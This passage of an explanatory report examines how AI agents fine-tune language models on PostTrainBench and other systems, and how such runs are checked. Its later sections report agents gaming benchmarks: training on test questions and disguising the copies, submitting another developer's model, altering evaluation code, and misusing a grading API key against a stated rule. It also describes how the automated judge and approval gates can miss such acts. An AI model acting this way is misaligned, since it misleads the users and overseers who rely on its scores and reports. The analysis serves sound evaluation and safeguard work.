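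The other 438 attempts have no recorded training runs, and the reason isn't given. Some of these may be gaps in the logs, but others are probably failures, since the weakest agents in PostTrainBench often submitted models no better than the untrained ones. Final scores for trained models exist for 83% of the Codex attempts, 62% of the OpenCode attempts and only 45% of the Claude Code attempts. The average of 3.8 training runs per attempt includes the 438 attempts with none, and the average among the other 900 is 5.7.

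Agents are therefore reliable in the sense that, once training is under way, they finish runs, repair crashes and usually end up with a better model than they started with. Individual attempts often fail to improve the model. Gao and colleagues found that only 19% of GPT-5.4's training attempts improved it.

The claim that execution leaves "limited headroom" is harder to defend. The best possible SFT score is unknown, but it is at least as high as any score reached with SFT. On HumanEval, the journal, skills and evaluator raised Opus 4.6's average by about 31 points, and in the run described above the agent reached the higher level without leaving SFT. If the plain agent also stayed with SFT, better execution could have raised its score by at least that much. Alibaba's own instruction-tuned model scores only 3.7 points higher than the runs with the aids.

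### Advice, extra tokens and a reviewer

Lim and colleagues examined one run on each of three tests and sorted the evaluator's suggestions into those about execution and those about strategy. The agent followed all 22 suggestions about execution, such as changing the learning rate or the output format, but none of the 21 about strategy.

The 21 refusals are not independent, because a suggestion counts again each time the evaluator repeats it. Eleven are refusals of the same suggestion to try RL on HumanEval. Three come from the AIME run, where the agent was already using RL and the evaluator wanted a short SFT stage first. In a separate AIME experiment, the agent skipped this stage after checking that the untrained model could already produce the right format, which Lim and colleagues treat as a sign that it understood the method. The HumanEval case is the most convincing of the three, because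 the journal recorded that SFT had stopped helping.

To test whether the agent needed more reasoning to find a better method, Lim and colleagues plotted the model's score against the number of tokens the agent had used. On GSM8K, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the tokens, and the last 11 million tokens added only 2.1 points. On HumanEval, the first half added 51.8 points and the second half 9.8. On AIME, about 14 million extra tokens led to one more correct answer. The agent used the extra tokens to refine its current method, but the plots don't show what it would have done with more reasoning when choosing a method.

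A human reviewer changed the agent's first choice of method for AIME, but the agent was no quicker to question the new one. The agent had proposed SFT on 10,000 to 30,000 examples. The reviewer asked for only enough SFT to teach the answer format, with most of the budget going to RL. The agent agreed, dropped the SFT stage as unnecessary and trained with GRPO. It reached its best score in the first few training runs. Most later models scored zero, yet the agent kept adjusting the learning rate and other settings without returning to its best saved version.

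### One instruction in the middle of a run

Lim and colleagues then intervened during training. For each test, they took a finished run and started two new branches from a model saved partway through. In one branch, they asked the agent to reconsider its strategy without naming an alternative. In the other, they told it to switch to a method they had chosen. For GSM8K and AIME, that method was GRPO. For HumanEval, it was training on generated solutions that passed their tests, followed by GRPO with unit tests as the reward. Each branch had only as much time as the original run had left at that point.

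| Test | Original run | Asked to reconsider | Told to switch | Average of three other runs with the same aids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 47.8% | 48.0% | 65.2% | 77.3% |
| HumanEval | 52.0% | 31.7% | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 2 of 30 | about 1.7 of 30 |

The agent kept SFT in all three branches even after being asked to reconsider, and changed the data mixture and settings instead. Its only change of algorithm was on AIME, where it switched from training all the weights to LoRA because an earlier job was still using the GPUs.

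Telling the agent to switch methods raised its score on every test. The 17.44-point gain on GSM8K is far too large to be chance on 1,319 questions. The 10.8-point gain on HumanEval is about two standard errors, and the gain of two correct answers on AIME could easily be chance.

The gains are less impressive when compared with the last column, which gives results from the main experiment. There the same agent had the same aids, hardware and time limit, but nobody told it to switch. Allowing for noise, the redirected branches did no better than those runs on HumanEval or AIME, and they did 12 points worse on GSM8K. The original GSM8K run was almost 30 points below the average of the three others, whose standard deviation was 3.8. Lim and colleagues say they picked the runs at random, but they don't explain the difference. The instruction improved a run that was going badly, which doesn't show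 that switching would improve a typical run.

### Was it a mistake to stay?

Staying with one method can make sense when time is short. Switching methods means writing a new program, which may crash, and RL also requires generating many answers. An agent with three hours left may do better by improving an SFT recipe that already works.

The mid-run experiment answers part of this objection. The agents had enough time to switch in all three cases, and on AIME the new training took about three and a half of the nearly five hours left. But these agents had four A800 GPUs, while those in the 1,338 runs had a single H100, so the same switch might not have fitted into an ordinary PostTrainBench run. Lim and colleagues also chose the branching point and the new method after seeing how the original run ended, which an agent in the middle of a run can't know.

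The agents' own switches had mixed results. Lim and colleagues found 35 changes of algorithm in just 16 runs, and 15 of the changes were back to SFT. In the best of the five cases they describe in detail, moving from SFT to DPO raised a model's win rate on creative writing from about 8% to 16.7%. Three others showed gains too small to mean much, and in the fifth the model got worse on an outside measure while its internal DPO score improved. At PostTrainBench's launch, Sonnet 4.6 used RL far more often than Opus 4.6 but scored lower.

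Fixing the execution can also improve results more than trying a new method. In a supplementary run on AIME with Qwen3-4B, GLM-5.2 found that a settings file was cutting answers off at 2,048 tokens. Removing the limit raised the scores of its two trained models from one and two correct answers to seven each. The redirected branch, which used a smaller base model, had gained two correct answers.

In some runs, the agent plainly should have changed course. GPT-5.2 trained Qwen3-4B for GSM8K thirteen times and submitted a model that scored 46.7% on 150 questions, against 50.7% for the untrained model. The evidence supports the view that agents persist too long with methods that aren't working, but it gives much less support to the claim that failing to switch is their main weakness.

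This analysis also leaves out the newest agents. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra score far higher in the November results that Zheng and colleagues reproduce, but nobody has published their switch rates. Fable 5's use of distillation suggests that newer agents may start with better methods, which would raise their scores even if they switched methods as often as older agents do.

Zheng and colleagues trained GLM-5.3 on records of past experiments and examined the quality of its choices. After training on all the records, the agent chose an acceptable training objective 79% of the time and an acceptable data source 84% of the time. When they left the poor decisions out of the loss, both figures rose to about 95%. The ratings appear to use the same criteria that were used to select the training material, so some of the improvement may only reflect the agent learning what the raters like.

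### Building the alternatives into the system

*TrainExplorer*, the system that scored 39.02 on PostTrainBench, addresses the problem by having the agent consider alternatives before training. Its planning agent reads an index of the paper library, opens the entries that seem relevant and lists candidate methods of several types, such as data selection, data synthesis, SFT and RL. It must also judge whether each method fits the base model and the ten-hour budget.

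To show why each attempt should change only one thing, *TrainExplorer* gives the example of an agent that adds worked reasoning to its training data and, in the same run, turns on packing, which joins short examples together to save GPU time. In the new system, each round has three steps:

1. The Idea Agent picks any earlier attempt, not necessarily the latest, and proposes one change to it.
2. The Builder Agent makes the change, reuses the rest of the earlier program and trains the model.
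3. The Critic Agent compares the two models' scores and their answers to the same questions, then records a lesson for later rounds.

The agent can return to an earlier attempt when a method isn't working, but each lesson it draws depends on a noisy comparison. On AIME, a difference of one or two questions is weak evidence of whether a change helped. Two changes that only work together will also look useless when tried separately.

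The system beat plain Claude Code with the same language model by 7.32 points overall, and its lead on the four base models ranged from 4.7 to 10.7 points. The improvement is therefore probably real, although the Claude Code scores come from the benchmark's public results, not from a new run alongside the system. On Qwen3-1.7B, the version without the planning stage did no better than plain Claude Code. This suggests that the list of alternatives matters more than the one-change rule, but results from a single base model are too noisy to settle it.

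The system's switch rate was 37.5%, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code. Lim and colleagues found about half that rate for Claude Code, so the two groups probably count changes differently. The system's high rate is partly due to its design, since the Idea Agent has to propose a change in every round and has a list of methods to draw on.

The system kept improving late in its runs. In one search on AIME, its best score rose from 13.3% after five hours to 33.3% after ten, while Claude Code stopped improving after five. But some of the late improvement was luck, because the system submits whichever model scored highest on the test during the search, and none of its final AIME scores, each averaged over three fresh evaluations, exceeded 26.7%.

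*RSI-Master* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes another system meant to stop agents getting stuck. Several agents explore different directions in parallel, and reviewers check the evidence before a main agent decides whether to continue, verify, branch or revise. Using Kimi K3 to train Qwen3-4B, the system averaged 54.5% across the seven tests, compared with 43.7% for Claude Code. The average fell to 44.7% without the reviewers and to 44.9% without the parallel exploration.

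Between the sixth and twelfth hours, the system gained 6.4 points, Codex 4.4 and Claude Code 1.8. Du and colleagues point out that slow late progress doesn't prove the other agents were locked into a strategy. They found eleven times when a review changed the main agent's next step, but they couldn't make the same count from the other agents' logs. The untrained model scores 64% on BFCL in their tests but 0% in PostTrainBench's own results, so their scores can't be compared with the official ones.

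### Six days instead of ten hours

A short budget can't explain the results of two case studies from July 2026. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central question of an unpublished paper and asked the paper's authors to grade the result as they would a conference submission. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in the open-source scaffold OpenClaw and had six days, $3,000 for its own model fees and a separate GPU budget.

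In one case, the agent investigated whether a language model's personality traits can be measured and controlled by changing its weights. It planned about 42 hours of exploration of three methods. The first method gave some encouraging results, so the agent dropped the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. A later comparison with a rival method overturned the agent's main claim.

The second question concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, such as patient records. The agent had to design an alarm for when the model's predictions on new data become much worse. It tried and rejected six approaches in fourteen hours, then spent most of the remaining time writing and revising a paper that argued against using the model's internal workings for such an alarm. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original study, called this reasoning a "proof by example" fallacy.

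The agents did all the engineering, which included running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented GPU machines that kept crashing. Humans only fixed a fault in OpenClaw, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. The original authors still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

Both agents had evidence that their papers were weak, because a reviewing agent read the drafts over about fifteen rounds and never recommended acceptance. The two agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither started again with a different approach. Each finished with more than half of its model budget unspent.

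These agents abandoned ambitious ideas too quickly, after small, weak tests, then settled on a less interesting one and changed course too rarely. Frequent switching in the first few hours would have been a bad sign here. A person in their position would also need to judge whether a test was strong enough to justify giving up on an idea.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw many of the same problems. The agent spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to develop the best one.

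The sample is very small, and the graders knew that an agent had written the papers. They had also already answered the questions in their own way, which might have made them harder to please. The task required a paper, so an agent that found nothing could not simply say so. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves without human help. These limitations don't easily explain two such low scores, but they leave open how agents would do on other questions.

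### Who decided to change the method

| Experiment | First method | Decision to look again | Choice of alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 1,338 PostTrainBench runs | agent | agent, rarely | agent |
| Review before training | agent proposed, human reviewer revised | nobody after training began | none |
| Branch asked to reconsider | agent | Lim and colleagues | agent, which kept SFT |
| Branch told to switch | agent | Lim and colleagues | Lim and colleagues |
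| *TrainExplorer* | agents, from a library of papers | required in every round by the system's design | agents, from their list of candidates |
| Case studies by Kirgis and colleagues | agent | agent, mostly in the first hours | agent |

In the branches where the agent was told to switch methods, it still wrote the RL program, prepared the data and ran the training. Lim and colleagues only decided that it should stop SFT and named the method to try next.

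## What goes wrong, and what keeps it in check?

An agent that stays too long with a weak method still reports a weak score, and a crash usually leaves an error message in the log, so the user can see that something is wrong. Failures that inflate the score are harder to notice. A misleading measurement can make a poor model look good even though nobody cheated. An agent that breaks the rules of a test, for example by training on its questions, can get a high score that doesn't reflect the model's ability.

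### Crashes, lost models and forgotten goals

Running out of GPU memory, hitting a time limit and using badly formatted data are common failures in fine-tuning, with or without an agent. In the supplementary runs by Lim and colleagues, a quarter of GLM-5.2's training launches failed. The timeout in the Gemma run used up more than half of Opus 4.5's ten hours. Hugging Face suggests a smaller batch or a larger GPU for memory errors, and a longer limit or faster settings for timeouts. It also advises a trial run on 100 examples before any long job, because a $0.50 trial can prevent a $30 failure. At those prices, trials save money overall if more than one in 60 prevents a failure.

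Some failures produce no error message. In one HumanEval run, GLM-5.2 trained and tested a model that did better than the one it submitted.

The scaffold can also be at fault. Until 4 May 2026, ml-intern could get stuck repeatedly trying to summarise a conversation that had grown too long for the language model. According to a comment in Hugging Face's code, each retry with Claude Opus cost about $3, and the cost didn't appear in the company's records because the session never got far enough to save its log. ml-intern now ends the session instead. Asking the user to approve each GPU job would not have helped, because the money went on model fees.

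NVIDIA reports other failures from its work with Codex, without saying how often they occur. After several rounds of context compression, Codex may forget the goal, the skills it loaded or the rules for stopping, so NVIDIA has it keep a session diary. Without machine-specific rules, Codex scatters logs, checkpoints and datasets across the disk. It also sometimes ends the session early when asked a question during a run. Asking a question mid-run is less risky in Hugging Face's tutorial, because the training job runs on another machine.

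Codex also gets stuck in a series of runs too small to show whether an idea works. NVIDIA says a human researcher "should easily spot" this and redirect the agent. A researcher probably would, but people who use an agent because they can't write training code are much less likely to notice.

### Scores that mislead without any cheating

Agents often save time by testing on a few questions. Lim and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's tests on 20 to 50 HumanEval problems overstated how well its models did on the full set. In their Fable 5 runs, the same untrained Qwen3-1.7B scored 16.0% on 50 GSM8K questions and 12.4% on all 1,319. The standard error with 50 questions is about five points, so a gap of this size is normal. In the run that used the smaller sample, the training loss improved, but the trained model scored only 2.0% on the full test.

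Choosing between models by their scores on a small test can double the reported result. Suppose an agent trains ten models for AIME and tests each on 30 questions, with a 1 in 30 chance of solving any given question. Each model would solve one question on average, but has about a 26% chance of solving two or more. If the models' errors are independent, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of the ten does so, which lets the agent report at least twice the average score.

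In the star-counting run, Codex picked its best checkpoint using the same 64 pictures that determined the final score. This did little harm there, because the chosen checkpoint and the last one had the same number of fully correct answers. But Codex could instead have used the 512 validation examples it had generated.

Faulty scoring code is harder to find because the reward can keep rising. In ai-trains-ai, the reward rose while the score ignored every tool call. Few counts of such faults have been published, partly because unnoticed faults can't be counted.

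### Broken rules in PostTrainBench

The agents that Rank and colleagues tested generally showed awareness of the rules against training on test data and submitting another developer's model. Many wrote in their logs that they had to avoid test data, and most took their training examples from other datasets. In one run, Claude identified Alibaba's instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B as good at calling functions, but kept to the base model after rereading the instructions.

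Agents sometimes broke the rules even when they knew them. Rank and colleagues audited the agents added to the benchmark later and found 23 cases of contamination, meaning test material in the training data, across five agents. Opus 4.6 had 12 cases in 84 runs (14%). Kimi K2.5 had contamination on four tests, and MiniMax M2.5 had it on GPQA and BFCL. GPT-5.3 Codex had one substantive case and Gemini 3.1 Pro had none.

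The audit found 12 contamination cases for Opus 4.6, eight of them on HumanEval. Opus 4.6 attempted HumanEval three times with each of four base models, and none of its cases involved SmolLM3. If each case is a separate run, the audit found contamination in eight of the nine HumanEval runs with the other three models. Contaminated runs receive the untrained model's score, which probably explains part of Opus 4.6's low HumanEval average of 24.7%.

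Some violations look more deliberate than others. Some agents put test questions into the training data, and MiniMax M2.5 wrote in a code comment that it wanted to overfit to GPQA. Others copied test problems into examples that they labelled as synthetic, and in one case Opus 4.6 disguised the copies. But Opus 4.6 also used a public dataset that contains problems derived from HumanEval, possibly by accident. GPT-5.1 Codex Max may also have used BFCL questions by mistake, since the dataset's "train" section holds the test questions and the agent often failed to realise this.

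The audit found one agent, Kimi K2.5, that submitted a model it hadn't trained. After all its attempts to train Qwen3-1.7B produced garbage, it submitted Alibaba's instruction-tuned version instead and said so in its script. Under an earlier, simpler prompt, Claude had downloaded an instruction-tuned model, and Codex had altered the evaluation software to raise its scores. Rank and colleagues responded by rewriting the prompt and adding an automatic judge.

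Rank and colleagues also found one case of a misused API key. A commercial OpenAI model grades two of the seven tests, so they supply a key for the evaluation script and forbid any other use. GPT-5.1 Codex Max acknowledged this rule early in a run on creative writing. After hours of failed training, it used the key to have another OpenAI model write training examples. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the agent's context by then.

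Rank and colleagues conclude that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, since Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most cases of cheating. The rest of their data doesn't support a clear trend. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no cases, while Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 cheated despite scoring only slightly above the untrained models.

### How the judge works and what it can miss

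The judge is another agent, GPT-5.1 Codex running in Codex CLI. Rank and colleagues give it the code from a run and tell it that a student wrote the code to train a certain model for a certain test. It decides whether the student trained on test data and whether they trained or submitted a different model, and it writes a one-line verdict on each question.

The student may look at the test questions, evaluate the model on them, and download other models to try. Training on the test questions with new answers is a violation. The instructions also list unclear cases as violations, but the judge must report no contamination if the arguments against it are stronger, so two judges could reasonably reach different verdicts on the same run.

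Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may miss violations or flag honest runs, and they publish no error rates. The judge works from the code, so it could miss a violation that appears only in the session log, or test questions hidden in a downloaded dataset with an innocuous name. It also belongs to the same model family as some of the agents it checks, so it may misread a dataset in the same way they do.

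The two verdicts don't cover every kind of cheating, such as misuse of an API key. In another run, Gemini 3 Pro changed the settings of the model it had trained so that the evaluation would use a chat template that the agent wasn't supposed to choose. The agent told the user about this in its final message, but the judge's instructions don't cover such changes.

An agent whose honest attempts have all failed loses nothing from the penalty, because it would have scored no better than the untrained model anyway. Kimi K2.5 was in this position when it submitted Alibaba's model.

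### Do newer models still do this?

Lim and colleagues rejected Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 for their main experiments because of uneven scores or contaminated training data, but they don't say which problem applied to which model. Their appendix covers only Fable 5, with two runs on each of three tests. They say some of these runs involved contamination and other cheating, including changes to the official evaluation interface, but don't say how many or which ones. In one AIME run, the agent's own evaluation gave a score of 13.3%, or four correct answers, while the official evaluation gave zero. They attribute that gap to a difference in evaluation method and don't call it cheating.

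The appendix is good evidence that at least one newer model still breaks the rules, but it can't show whether the newer models do so more often than Opus 4.6. One contaminated run out of six, for example, would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to 64%.

In the audit by Rank and colleagues, Opus 4.6 had the most contamination cases, mainly on HumanEval. HumanEval is also where a separate study got its largest gain from giving Opus 4.6 a journal, skills and an evaluator. That study describes no similar audit of its own runs, so contamination could account for some of the gain.

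### Approval before a paid job

The most visible safeguard is a person who has to say yes before the agent spends money. The tools differ in when they ask:

| Tool and mode | What needs approval | Limit on spending |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's training skill, December 2025 tutorial | each training job | time limit of each job |
| ml-intern, interactive | GPU jobs and GPU sandboxes; creating repositories; overwriting or deleting files on Hugging Face | none |
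| ml-intern, single command (headless) | only jobs that repeat on a schedule | none |
| ml-intern through its API | any action that would exceed the spending cap | $5 a session by default |
| Codex in Auto-Review mode | extra review of actions that need more rights than the sandbox allows | time limit in NVIDIA's prompt |

The two rows for ml-intern without the API are based on Hugging Face's code from May 2026, which caps spending only in web sessions. The code also lets ml-intern run shell commands and edit files on the user's own computer without asking for approval. KDnuggets' *Getting Started with Hugging Face ML Intern* recommends the interactive mode for beginners and warns them not to approve everything blindly.

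Codex has three permission modes, called Default, Auto-Review and Full Access. NVIDIA considers Auto-Review a reasonable starting point and would use Full Access only if the user is comfortable with the security settings. These modes control what Codex may do on the machine, but they don't control cost. In NVIDIA's set-up, the user had already rented the GPU, so the hourly charge continued whether or not Codex asked for permission.

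User approval works well for stopping jobs that are obviously too long or too expensive. It works much less well against bad data or a poor learning rate, because the user may not see these or know how to judge them. Approval can also become a formality. For example, when ml-intern's API pauses with several actions waiting, the caller has to approve or reject all of them together.

### Tokens with limited rights

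An access token lets a program act on someone's account, and its permissions apply regardless of what the agent remembers or decides. To train on Hugging Face, the agent needs a token that can write to the user's repositories, plus a separate permission to start jobs. Hugging Face's training skill tells the agent to check for this permission with a cheap job before launching a long one. KDnuggets notes that a read-only token is enough for exploring, and recommends giving ml-intern a GitHub token that can only read public repositories.

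According to Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation*, the login command saves a token on the user's machine and renews it automatically as long as the user keeps using it. An agent that runs commands under that user's account can normally use the same token, even weeks later and for a different task.

Any access a token grants can be misused. PostTrainBench's agents needed the OpenAI key to run the tests, and only a written rule barred them from using it for anything else. A key that worked only with the grading model would have blocked the request that GPT-5.1 Codex Max made, though the agent could still have asked the grading model to write its examples. Running the grader on another machine would have kept the key from the agents.

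### Spending and time limits

Hugging Face's *ML Intern API* describes the most explicit spending limit among these tools. Each session has a default limit of $5, which the caller can raise to as much as $500. The estimated cost of jobs, sandboxes and the agent's own model calls counts towards it. The session pauses before any action that would exceed the limit, and pauses again immediately if the caller approves the action without raising the limit. The cheapest GPU costs $0.75 an hour, so $5 pays for less than seven hours on it. Model fees like the $4.62 in the Gemma run would leave 38 cents for training.

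These are estimates, and the bill on the user's account can differ. Cancelling a request through the API leaves any launched job running, so the user has to stop the job separately. In the May code, however, interrupting the agent cancels its running jobs.

The command-line version of ml-intern relies on its 300-step limit instead, which limits cost only loosely because a single step can launch a job that runs for hours. Hugging Face also built the software to prompt the agent to continue if it stops with unfinished items in its plan. This helps when agents quit early, but it may also keep an agent spending money on a plan that no longer makes sense.

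The training services' controls, such as the time limit on Hugging Face Jobs and Prime Intellect's deletion of a rented machine when the credit runs out, also limit the money lost on a bad run. But they can destroy a model that the agent hasn't copied elsewhere, and they can't detect a scoring bug in a training loop.

NVIDIA recommends setting a time limit, a GPU budget or a maximum number of experiments before a long session starts. Codex gets such a limit in its prompt and can fail to follow the stopping rules in a long session, so a limit that the service enforces is safer.

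### A test the agent can't reach, and a person who reads the log

PostTrainBench can't hide its tests, because the questions are public and the agents have unrestricted internet access. Someone training a model for their own use can hide theirs. The shop with 10,000 support conversations could keep 500 of them on a computer the agent can't access and score the finished model on them once. If reviewers accept 80% of the replies, the standard error is about 1.8 points. The test would expose a model that had learned only the training questions, a lucky choice between versions or a reward that the model had learned to exploit, but not a mistake in the final scoring itself.

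Logs can reveal behavior that a score can't. For example, the record of what GPT-5.1 Codex Max wrote and ran clearly shows the misuse of the OpenAI key. ml-intern can upload every session to a private dataset on the user's account, where a viewer displays each step.

Few people will read a whole log. Rank and colleagues put the average run by GPT-5.1 Codex Max at about 964,000 tokens, although some of that may be the same context counted repeatedly. A reader with half an hour could start with the agent's final message, the scripts that prepare the data and a few of the trained model's answers. The reader would have found Gemini 3 Pro's change to the settings in its final message, and what Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 did in their scripts, where both agents described it. To find the problems that Opus 4.6 disguised, the reader would have had to compare the training examples with the test.
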